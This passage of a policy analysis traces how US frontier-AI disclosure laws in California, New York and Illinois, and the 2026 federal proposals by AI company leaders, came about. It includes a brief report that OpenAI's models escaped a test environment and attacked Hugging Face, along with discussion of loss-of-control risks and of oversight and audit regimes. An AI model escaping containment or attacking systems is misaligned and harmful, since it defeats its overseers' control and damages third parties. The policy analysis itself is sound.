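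He was less opposed to preemption than the headlines suggested. He wanted state laws to be narrow too, and wrote that the federal standard could supersede them once it existed. A state that preferred strict liability or mandatory audits might then have lost the power to require them. The new duties, like the framework rules in SB 1047, would have added little to what Anthropic was already doing.

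### The case for a single set of rules

The best argument for national rules is that a developer trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily build one version for Texas and another for New York. If two states require different tests, the developer has to run both, and if their requirements are incompatible, it has to withdraw from one of them. In practice the strictest large state may set the rule for the whole country, although most Americans cannot vote in its elections.

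OpenAI's national security argument against SB 1047 also favors federal rules over state laws. Start-ups may also struggle to comply with many different state laws unless they are exempt, as they are under SB 53. Google can pay lawyers in 50 states, but a start-up may not be able to.

OpenAI had made a detailed request for relief from state AI laws before Altman testified. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, signed by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, the company proposed that developers receive this relief in return for voluntarily giving the federal government access to their models for security testing. The submission cited 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That count reflects the work of following state legislation but overstates the burden of complying, because most bills fail and most of these had nothing to do with frontier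 safety. When the House voted on the freeze, no state had yet enacted a disclosure law for frontier developers, so the patchwork that most worried the chief executives was still a prediction.

In a submission to the White House that month, Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. The Financial Times reported in June that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had lobbied for the freeze. After it failed, Meta put tens of millions of dollars into political committees to support state candidates who favoured lighter regulation, which suggests it expected the states to remain important.

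Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the Senate a more careful answer than Altman did. He compared Cruz's learning period to the early treatment of the internet, said many details needed work, and wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". Earlier in the hearing he had warned against requiring advance approval. The two statements are compatible if a review informs the government without giving it a veto, though Smith didn't explain the difference. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, later criticised the idea of banning state regulation and said good rules could speed up progress, which left Microsoft's position on the freeze unclear.

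Smith also told the committee that the United States never passed a national privacy law, and that most American companies of any size now follow Europe's rules at home because a single system is more efficient. He meant that a country without its own standard ends up with somebody else's. The example weakens Altman's complaint about 50 sets of rules, since it shows that companies can often follow the strictest set everywhere. They may dislike that, but it is less chaotic than following 50 separate systems.

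Investors had their own reasons for wanting uniform rules. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the data centre company CoreWeave, told senators that an expensive facility could end up in a state whose laws prevented its full use. Andreessen Horowitz proposed that Congress regulate the development of models and that states punish harmful uses of them. For catastrophic risks, this would leave prevention entirely to Congress, because states could act only after the damage was done.

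Much of this disagreement is about what a federal law would contain. A federal law can set minimum rules that states may add to (a floor), or it can set the only permitted rules (a ceiling). Companies that want uniformity need a ceiling. Legislators who fear that Congress will set weak rules, or fail to update them, have reason to insist on a floor, or at least ask for a strong federal standard before they give up state powers. The proposed freeze would have restricted state rules, as a ceiling does, without setting any federal safety standard.

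### The executive order and the White House recommendations

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in late 2025, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding, as in Cruz's version of the freeze.

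A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress has given it, can preempt them, and a lawsuit against a state law succeeds only if a judge finds that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. State AI laws therefore stayed in force after the order, although the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding could discourage legislatures from passing new ones.

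The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. This seems similar to Amodei's proposal, but the order did not specify what AI developers would have to disclose. The commission regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, and its authority to regulate AI developers is doubtful.

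Andreessen Horowitz welcomed the push for federal legislation and later in December published its own outline of a law, including a national transparency standard for models. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that wants safeguards for frontier models and opposes preempting state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. A rival group, Leading the Future, had already raised more than $100 million to campaign for a single, lighter national framework. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation does not establish OpenAI's position, though the two are hard to separate entirely.

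The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026. They would bar states from regulating the development of AI and from penalising developers when others use their models to break the law. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children, decide where data centres may be built and set rules for their own use of AI. Congress would create no new agency and rely on existing regulators and industry standards.

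This was narrower than the 2025 freeze and close to the division of labour Andreessen Horowitz had proposed. It also matched much of what Altman told the Senate in 2025, but included nothing like the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023. For Anthropic, it mainly lacked a requirement that frontier developers publish their safety plans and test results, which Amodei had made the condition for superseding state law. The ban on penalties for third-party misuse would also have ruled out the kind of deterrence Anthropic had recommended for SB 1047.

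The recommendations had no legal force. Members of Congress then drafted their own bills, one of which would preempt state laws for only three years. Developers still had to comply with the disclosure laws that California and New York had enacted in the meantime.

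## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three are disclosure laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315. Their support is hard to interpret because legislators had already dropped several duties that developers resisted in 2024.

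### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom's working group spent several months on a report about regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which published the report in June 2025. Wiener said he had written SB 53 to match it. The table compares SB 53 with the bill Newsom vetoed.

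| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety framework | Has to satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Describes the developer's own approach |
| Release of a model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
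| Ability to shut models down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
| State oversight | A new board and binding audit rules | An emergency agency receives reports, and another agency suggests new definitions |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Wide protection, with some for contractors | Only employees who work on critical incident risks |
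| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Included | Kept |
| Largest fine | 10% of a model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally. These summaries are useful because a company may run a powerful model for months before selling it, and the public reports cover only released models.

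Wiener narrowed SB 53 in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Besides removing the audits, he removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers, made the internal-use assessments confidential, and protected companies from penalties for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Some other changes made the bill stricter. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the September text lowered the number to 50. The September text also gave frontier developers below the revenue threshold some light reporting duties.

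The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies that might have to pay it. It applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%. Before the September amendments, the maximum fine was $10 million and the revenue threshold was $100 million, so a fine could reach about 10% of a year's revenue. Part of the fall from 10% to 0.2% comes from the higher threshold. For a developer that remained covered, the maximum fine fell tenfold. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit would also damage a company's reputation, but the fine alone would probably not deter a company that wanted to depart from its framework.

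### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after Wiener's amendments. Anthropic (2025) argued mainly that the duties matched what it and other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already did voluntarily, and that without a law, competing companies might be tempted to cut back on safety work and disclosure as their models became more powerful. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but did not think California should wait for them.

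Amodei gave his own reasons in an interview with KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. He said Anthropic had tested its models for catastrophic risks while growing fast, so other large companies could do the same. He liked the exemption for smaller companies because he did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. He complained that the "precise tests" in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and soon outdated. That criticism is a little unfair to the final version of the bill, which required detailed tests but let each developer choose them.

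Amodei's argument is good evidence that a company like his can afford the duties. It is weaker evidence that they make anyone safer, because a law that formalises existing practice changes little at the companies that already follow it. Such a law helps if it keeps one of those companies from later abandoning the practice, or if it gets other developers to adopt it.

SB 53 also included several changes that Anthropic had sought in 2024 and the legislature had refused. It allows 15 days to report incidents and omits the checks on cloud customers. Its definition of catastrophe excludes lawful federal activity and has no catch-all clause. Anthropic got only part of what it had wanted on whistleblowers. The bill covers fewer employees than SB 1047 did, but it still protects those who report a serious danger at a company that has not broken any rule.

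However, SB 53 lacks the main source of deterrence in Anthropic's 2024 proposal, because it does not direct courts to consider the quality of a company's framework after a catastrophe.

Anthropic did ask for more in its public announcement. It warned that the computing threshold could miss some powerful models, wanted companies to disclose more about their tests, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. Only days before, Wiener had removed the attorney general's power to update the definitions. The committee's analysis reprints much of the same text from Anthropic's letter, but without these three requests, so a legislator who read only the analysis would have thought Anthropic was more satisfied with the bill than its announcement suggested.

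### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had written to Newsom on 11 August, while the legislature could still change the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane did not mention SB 53 or any other bill.

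His case against duplication was reasonable, because if a developer has already written a framework for the European Union, a second one for California does little for the developer or the public. He also repeated OpenAI's national security argument for leaving the testing to federal agencies.

But the two routes to compliance would have had different effects. The European code at least contains detailed safety commitments, although officials in Brussels would have checked them and California would have lost its own incident reports. A federal agreement was voluntary, and the agency could test a company's models but not fine the company for ignoring its own safety framework. Lehane also asked the state to accept a signature as compliance, without saying what should happen if a company signed and then broke its promises.

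Lehane wanted California to exempt small developers too. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) said that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot". This amounts to an admission that cost was not OpenAI's own main problem. Legislators had also largely met the request already, because the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed a $100 million revenue threshold in July.

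OpenAI got a small part of the rest. SB 53 lets the state's emergency agency accept federal rules or guidance in place of its own incident reporting rules if they are at least as strict. Neither the European code nor a private agreement with a federal agency qualifies. After Newsom signed the bill, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed it as a path towards harmonising state and federal policy.

The September analysis lists OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent of the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against it. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the company had collaborated with California lawmakers on the legislation. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI could describe lobbying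 to narrow the bill as collaboration. KQED links to a Politico report whose web title mentions "apparent input" from OpenAI and others in the September amendments, but the title doesn't establish which changes OpenAI requested.

### Meta and the trade associations

Meta is also missing from the register. After Newsom signed the law, a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step towards balanced regulation.

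The trade associations did take formal positions. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. CalChamber and its partners wanted the bill to say that a developer was not responsible for a model after someone else substantially modified it. They considered quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being fined, because they thought a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error.

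The request about modified models was sensible, especially for open-weight developers. The 60-day correction period would have been easier to defend for late paperwork than for ignoring a safety framework. A developer could have violated its framework, waited for the state to notice and then complied without penalty.

These requests probably came too late anyway. The committee heard the bill on 11 September, and the legislature gave its final approval on 13 September. California normally requires a bill's final wording to be in print for 72 hours before a vote, so new amendments would have missed the deadline. OpenAI wrote about a month before the final vote, so it had a much better chance of changing the bill than Anthropic, which wrote five days before the vote and was in effect deciding whether to support a finished text. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore a clearer judgement of SB 53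 than OpenAI's letter, but a less useful guide to what legislators should have amended.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

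Opponents argued that the bill would discourage companies from offering their models in New York and would add to a patchwork of state laws. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that month that the company had no official position on the bill, but he worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Gounardes replied that the bill did not apply to smaller companies because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The bill did set that threshold, but Clark's concern might still have applied to a small company that had raised a lot of money and spent most of it on training.

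Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill after the legislature had voted. She signed it in December, days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, on the understanding that legislators would pass a chapter amendment in 2026. The amended law uses SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and much of its wording. It has no ban on risky releases, and it cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

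Sources disagree about whether New York's law requires outside audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state passed an audit requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) agrees that the New York law requires no audits. But Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that it requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. The law firm's reading is probably safer, since its article compares the three statutes and CSIS also found no audit requirement in New York.

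Sources also disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine says the law has no such protections, whereas the California committee's September 2025 analysis describes protections for employees and contractors. The committee cited an early print of the bill, so New York legislators may have removed these protections before Hochul became involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signing and repeated their calls for a federal law. The signed bill closely resembled the California law they already had to follow, so their approval is weak evidence of what they thought of the version the legislature passed in June. Others in the industry remained hostile, and a political committee backed by AI investors campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress.

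### Two bills in Illinois

The companies divided more clearly over Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". It defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by weapons or by crimes a model committed largely unsupervised. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety framework and a transparency report and follow the framework before releasing the model. The protection did not cover harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

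In practice, the protection would have shielded developers from liability for negligence, which usually means failing to take reasonable care. If a developer overlooked an obvious weakness in its safeguards and a terrorist used the model to kill 100 people, the victims' families could not have recovered damages from the developer, provided it had published the required documents and its mistake fell short of recklessness. The protection covered only critical harms, so the developer could still have been liable for the same mistake if fewer than 100 people were killed or seriously injured.

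A reasonable argument for giving some protection from lawsuits to companies that publish and follow a framework is that it gives them a reason to do both. But SB 3444 offered companies a very large benefit while requiring very little of them. It would have accepted compliance with a substantially similar law in another state, so a company that already followed SB 53 might have gained the protection without doing anything new. The bill also contained both alternatives that Lehane had requested in California, the European code and an agreement with a federal agency, which makes it likely that OpenAI, or somebody who agreed with it, had influenced the text.

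OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". His objection is consistent with Anthropic's position on SB 1047, when the company wanted the threat of liability to make developers careful. Two law professors also criticised the bill in Munis's article. Anat Lior said that a company engaged in highly dangerous activities is typically liable whatever its state of mind. Gabriel Weil, who had worked with legislators elsewhere on bills to increase developers' liability, said the protection was out of proportion to the requirements.

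Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. As Munis describes it, that bill combined disclosure requirements with duties to protect children, and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, while OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT, so the child-protection provisions would probably have burdened OpenAI more.

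SB 3444 was still in a Senate committee in late March, and experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that by May, Lehane was calling OpenAI's blanket support for the bill an oversight and saying the company had never supported the liability protection. This explanation is hard to accept because the liability protection was the main content of the bill, and the framework and transparency report were only conditions for receiving it. Without the protection, a developer would have had no reason to comply. OpenAI may have cared most about recognition of the European code and federal agreements, but that would mean it endorsed the bill without properly considering its central clause.

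### The audits in SB 315

SB 315 largely copies SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Its most important addition is an annual audit by an outside body.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require that the documents stay on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency duties, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary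 and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

An auditor could therefore catch a company that promised to run a test but skipped it. The audit is less useful if the framework is weak. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something risky. He wanted outsiders to evaluate the models' risks as well as the paperwork.

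TechNet objected that the auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection has merit, because the bill tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards in a field that has few. But checking whether a company followed its own plan is less subjective than deciding whether the plan was good enough. The audits don't start until 2028, which gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

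OpenAI and Anthropic did not join TechNet's criticism. Anthropic said it was the first AI developer to support SB 315, and its representatives attended the signing. Lehane praised the bill for setting clear expectations on safety, incident reporting and accountability. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer, also of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the company still considered the federal government well placed to lead, but that California, New York and Illinois could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism".

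Governing reports that the bill passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, while Dougherty gives 2028. The Senate's text may explain the difference, since it delays the framework and audit duties until 2028 but does not delay incident reports.

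### Whether the companies changed or the bills did

The table shows the two companies' positions and how the burden changed between 2024 and 2026. The percentages give the maximum fine for a first violation as a share of the revenue threshold.

| Text | Maximum first fine | Share of threshold revenue | Annual audits | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 as passed | At least about $10 million | No revenue threshold | Yes | Cautiously favourable | Opposed |
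| SB 53 before September 2025 | $10 million | 10% | From 2030 | Had not endorsed it | Asked for other ways to comply |
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | 0.2% | No | Endorsed | No registered position |
| RAISE Act after amendment | $1 million | 0.2% | No | Favourable | Favourable |
| SB 315 | $1 million | 0.2% | From 2028 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The bills changed more than Anthropic's position did. The company recommended published frameworks and limited enforcement in July 2024, and the legislatures came closer to that proposal with each bill. Its support for SB 315 is also consistent with its position in 2024, when it did not ask Wiener to remove the audits from SB 1047.

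Lower compliance costs explain less of OpenAI's behaviour. They could account for its change from opposing SB 1047 in 2024 to welcoming the New York law in 2025, but OpenAI also supported Illinois's SB 315, which was more demanding than California's SB 53. The extra cost was small, though, because a developer that already had to publish a framework in California could use much the same one in Illinois and mainly had to add an annual audit.

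In August 2024, OpenAI could also hope that defeating SB 1047 would leave regulation to Congress. By spring 2026, Congress had twice failed to preempt state laws, and California's was in force. If OpenAI had defeated SB 315, Illinois might have passed a law less compatible with the other states'. Supporting a third, similar law helped the company get some of the uniformity it had wanted from the federal government. This seems to explain its support better than a general change of mind about regulation, especially as OpenAI had been supporting SB 3444 only weeks earlier.

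The best evidence of a real change came on 21 August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing as well as after release. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The request followed a July incident in which OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such requirements would be a burden on developers, since OpenAI said its own new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

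OpenAI had already begun to pay for the measures it was asking legislatures to require. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. While the $500 million threshold remains, the full duties do not apply to most start-ups, so the rivals most affected would be other large developers. Kimura's concern would be much more serious if a legislature adopted OpenAI's proposal and later lowered the threshold.

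## The laws the chief executives proposed in summer 2026

After three years of responding to bills written by others, chief executives published their own proposals in the summer of 2026. OpenAI proposed that a federal body test the most capable models before release but have no power to block them. Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body that would eventually decide which models could enter the American market. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought the bigger danger was a few institutions controlling AI. Critics said these plans would slow the industry, protect the companies that wrote them, or override state laws before anything could replace them.

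### From judging bills to drafting them

Executives had suggested rules before, such as the licence Altman proposed in 2023 and the disclosure standard Amodei proposed in 2025. By June 2026, policymakers in Washington were looking for legislative text. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the White House dismissed the national security risks of AI for months and then changed course. At the start of June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance.

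OpenAI's nine-page blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is dated 2 June. On 10 June Amodei published his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic (2026) released a more detailed companion, the Advanced AI Framework. Hassabis published the third plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg, followed on 10 August.

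These texts commit their companies to different degrees. No executive signed OpenAI's blueprint. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman described a different plan in the Financial Times, a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis signed his essay, but he heads a division of Alphabet and does not present the plan as Google's position. Zuckerberg controls Meta and published his essay on its corporate website, so it is the hardest of the four texts for a company to disown.

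Legislators learn more from a company's draft than from its letter about a bill, because a company can list a bill's faults without saying what it would accept. But these plans are outlines, and someone would still have to write the definitions. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated OpenAI's plan provision by provision in a paper with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She warned that a ready-made plan with an urgent timetable could lead Congress to adopt it instead of taking the time to weigh other interests.

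The table compares the proposals. The entries for Zuckerberg rely mainly on Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a critical column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis | Zuckerberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models; no figure | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Any developer whose model reaches benchmark scores set by the new body | No threshold reported |
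| Who tests | A federal body before release, plus certified private assessors and annual auditors | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | No testing scheme reported |
| Which risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that worsens these | Cyberattacks, biological threats, other high-risk areas, deception | Mainly concentration of power; some attention to biological attacks and recursive self-improvement |
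| Can government block a release? | No | Yes, under several optional designs | Not at first; later a model would have to pass to enter the US market | No such power reported |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences"; no amount | Rise with repeat violations and global revenue; no amount | None beyond exclusion from the market | None reported |
| State laws | Preempted where they cover the same risks, once a federal framework is in place | Preempted only by an equally strong federal law, and narrowly | Not mentioned | No request reported |
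| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered if they reach the frontier scores | Favours wide release |

Axios called the proposals of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis "remarkably similar", and reported that all three wanted a body able to limit access to dangerous systems. But OpenAI's blueprint rules out giving that power to the main institution it proposes. The three agreed that outsiders should test the models, but companies could still disagree about what should happen if a model failed.

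### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, mainly by giving a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Once CAISI had enough expertise and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response.

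A mandatory test with no veto is a middle position between the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 and his opposition to heavy-handed approval in 2025. It keeps one official from deciding what the public may use, and it gives customers and journalists a government assessment when they most need one.

Khan accepted that this could work for most risks but called it the design's weakest point when the risk is a catastrophe. Publishing a warning does not stop the release, and a later lawsuit does not undo a biological attack. She also criticised OpenAI's deadline rule, under which a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish in time. The rule protects companies from an agency that delays applications for months, but the test lapses when CAISI is busiest, and Congress could weaken the requirement by underfunding the agency. Khan preferred a limited extension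 to automatic permission.

OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which might put more pressure on developers. The blueprint does not explain how this fits with the deadline rule. If CAISI missed the deadline, a developer could apparently sell its model to everyone except the federal government, so it would still have a reason to wait for the result.

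The blueprint's rule on incidents covered only those "involving deployed models", but by August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking California to require monitoring during training and testing too. OpenAI had also changed its position on liability since the spring, when it supported Illinois's SB 3444, which contained a liability shield. The blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" but does not state what standard of care a court should apply.

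### Preemption before measurement

Khan's most serious criticism is about the order in which Congress would act. The parts of the plan that protect the public depend on methods and institutions that do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and there are few qualified assessors to certify. OpenAI left this work to CAISI. It also did not define "severe risk", a term on which several duties depend. Khan compared this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which after four years still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident.

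Congress can displace state law much faster, because that takes only a clause in a statute. If it enacted the whole framework at once, CAISI might not be ready to test anything until years after California lost the use of SB 53. Khan concluded that OpenAI had specified preemption "far more fully" than the measurements the rest of the framework relied on.

That wording is too strong. OpenAI wrote about two sentences on preemption, and Khan warned that its scope, state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", could cause years of litigation. Preemption is easier to enact than the tests, but OpenAI did not draft it much more carefully. The blueprint also says that Congress should preempt state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". There is no gap if that means a framework that is already working, but Khan's fear is justified if it means one that Congress has only enacted.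 Congress could settle this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI has published its methods and completed some evaluations.

Khan also warned that, even with careful timing and a neutral statute, the companies could influence what counts as dangerous, because CAISI would develop its methods with them and use measurements they supplied. She suggested that government staff assess the models themselves, and doubted that the country needed a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier developers.

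### Why Amodei moved from disclosure to binding tests

Amodei explained why Anthropic, which asked only for disclosure in 2025, wanted binding tests a year later. He said regulation is difficult in general because officials often lack the information to weigh its costs and benefits, and because by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are hard to control. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but the company did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for and reduce them.

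A law written then could have repeated a problem with Anthropic's own policy, which missed some of the main risks while minor items took up most of the compliance effort. Amodei therefore wanted companies to publish their procedures, test results and incidents first. Legislators could later use that evidence to write rules for the risks that turned out to be real.

He believed that moment had come because Mythos had shown that a model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He now compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He said models should have to undergo testing and auditing, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that the government should be able to block or reverse their release.

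The argument is strongest for cyberattacks. For biological weapons and loss of control, Amodei wrote only that the risks "may soon follow" or "may not be far behind", which is closer to what he said in 2024. He could reasonably answer that nobody should wait for a biological attack before requiring tests for it, but the same reasoning would have supported binding tests two years earlier, which weakens his explanation for the delay.

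People can also know that a danger is real without knowing how to test for it. Anthropic's framework describes frontier AI evaluation as "young" and says that there is no mature group of independent evaluators. To avoid rigid rules, it names four risks but doesn't prescribe the tests. At least once a year, an agency would review which developers the law covered, and it could also update its guidance. The framework leaves a lot to evaluators' judgement, which Anthropic evidently now considers safer than a fixed list of tests.

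In his account of 2025, Amodei lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, although the company had no official position on the bill in the month the legislature passed it.

### What Anthropic would let the government do

Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's and the same as the European one. According to estimates CSIS cited in May, it would raise the number of models above the threshold from about three to about eighteen, though the financial conditions would exclude some of them. In 2025 Anthropic called SB 53's higher threshold "an acceptable starting point". The alternative condition of $1 billion in research spending would also cover a well-funded laboratory that had not started selling anything. SB 53's full duties would not apply to such a laboratory.

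A covered developer would publish a safety framework, a report on each significant new model and, every six months, a report on its overall risks. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to engage an independent evaluator with access to its best models and its unredacted reports. The evaluator would state in a published review whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic recognised that companies might pick the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and that highly rated ones might receive assignments at random. It wrote that a government agency would ideally do the evaluations, which is close to what Khan recommended.

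The framework is less definite about blocking models than the essay is. It gives legislators a range of options and says they could start with a lighter version. In one option, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could also require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies.

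Another optional safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If the agency thought an evaluator had been far too generous, it would then have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials, one of Anthropic's main worries about SB 1047, but it would make the choice of evaluator very important.

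Anthropic's framework also does not expressly require the outside evaluation to take place before release. An evaluator might first examine a model in a review of the six-monthly report, after people had been using it for some time. The FAA, by contrast, certifies a type of aircraft before airlines carry passengers in it. Axios reported that Amodei wanted an agency that could block a release immediately, "from Day 1", which fits his comparison with the FAA better than it fits the framework. A legislator who wanted such an agency would have to add a rule requiring testing before release.

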